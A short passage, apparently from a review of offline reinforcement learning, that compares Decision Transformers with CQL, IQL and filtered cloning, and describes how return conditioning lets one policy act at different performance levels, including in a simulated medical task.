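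These comparisons give little reason to choose an ordinary Decision Transformer if the only goal is the highest average return. CQL or IQL is usually a better starting point when rewards are frequent, and filtered cloning is a simpler one when rewards come only at the end and the data contain enough good trajectories. If chance strongly affects returns, filtering has the same problem with luck as return conditioning, and a value-based method is safer even if it is harder to train.

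Return conditioning is more useful when one model has to perform at several levels. The traffic-control study *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) points out that CQL and IQL each produce a single fixed policy. Changing the level of performance would normally require more training. In a simulated medical task, Pei and colleagues varied Doctor's target return to make one trained policy treat patients more cautiously or more aggressively, trading clinical benefit against the risk of adverse events.
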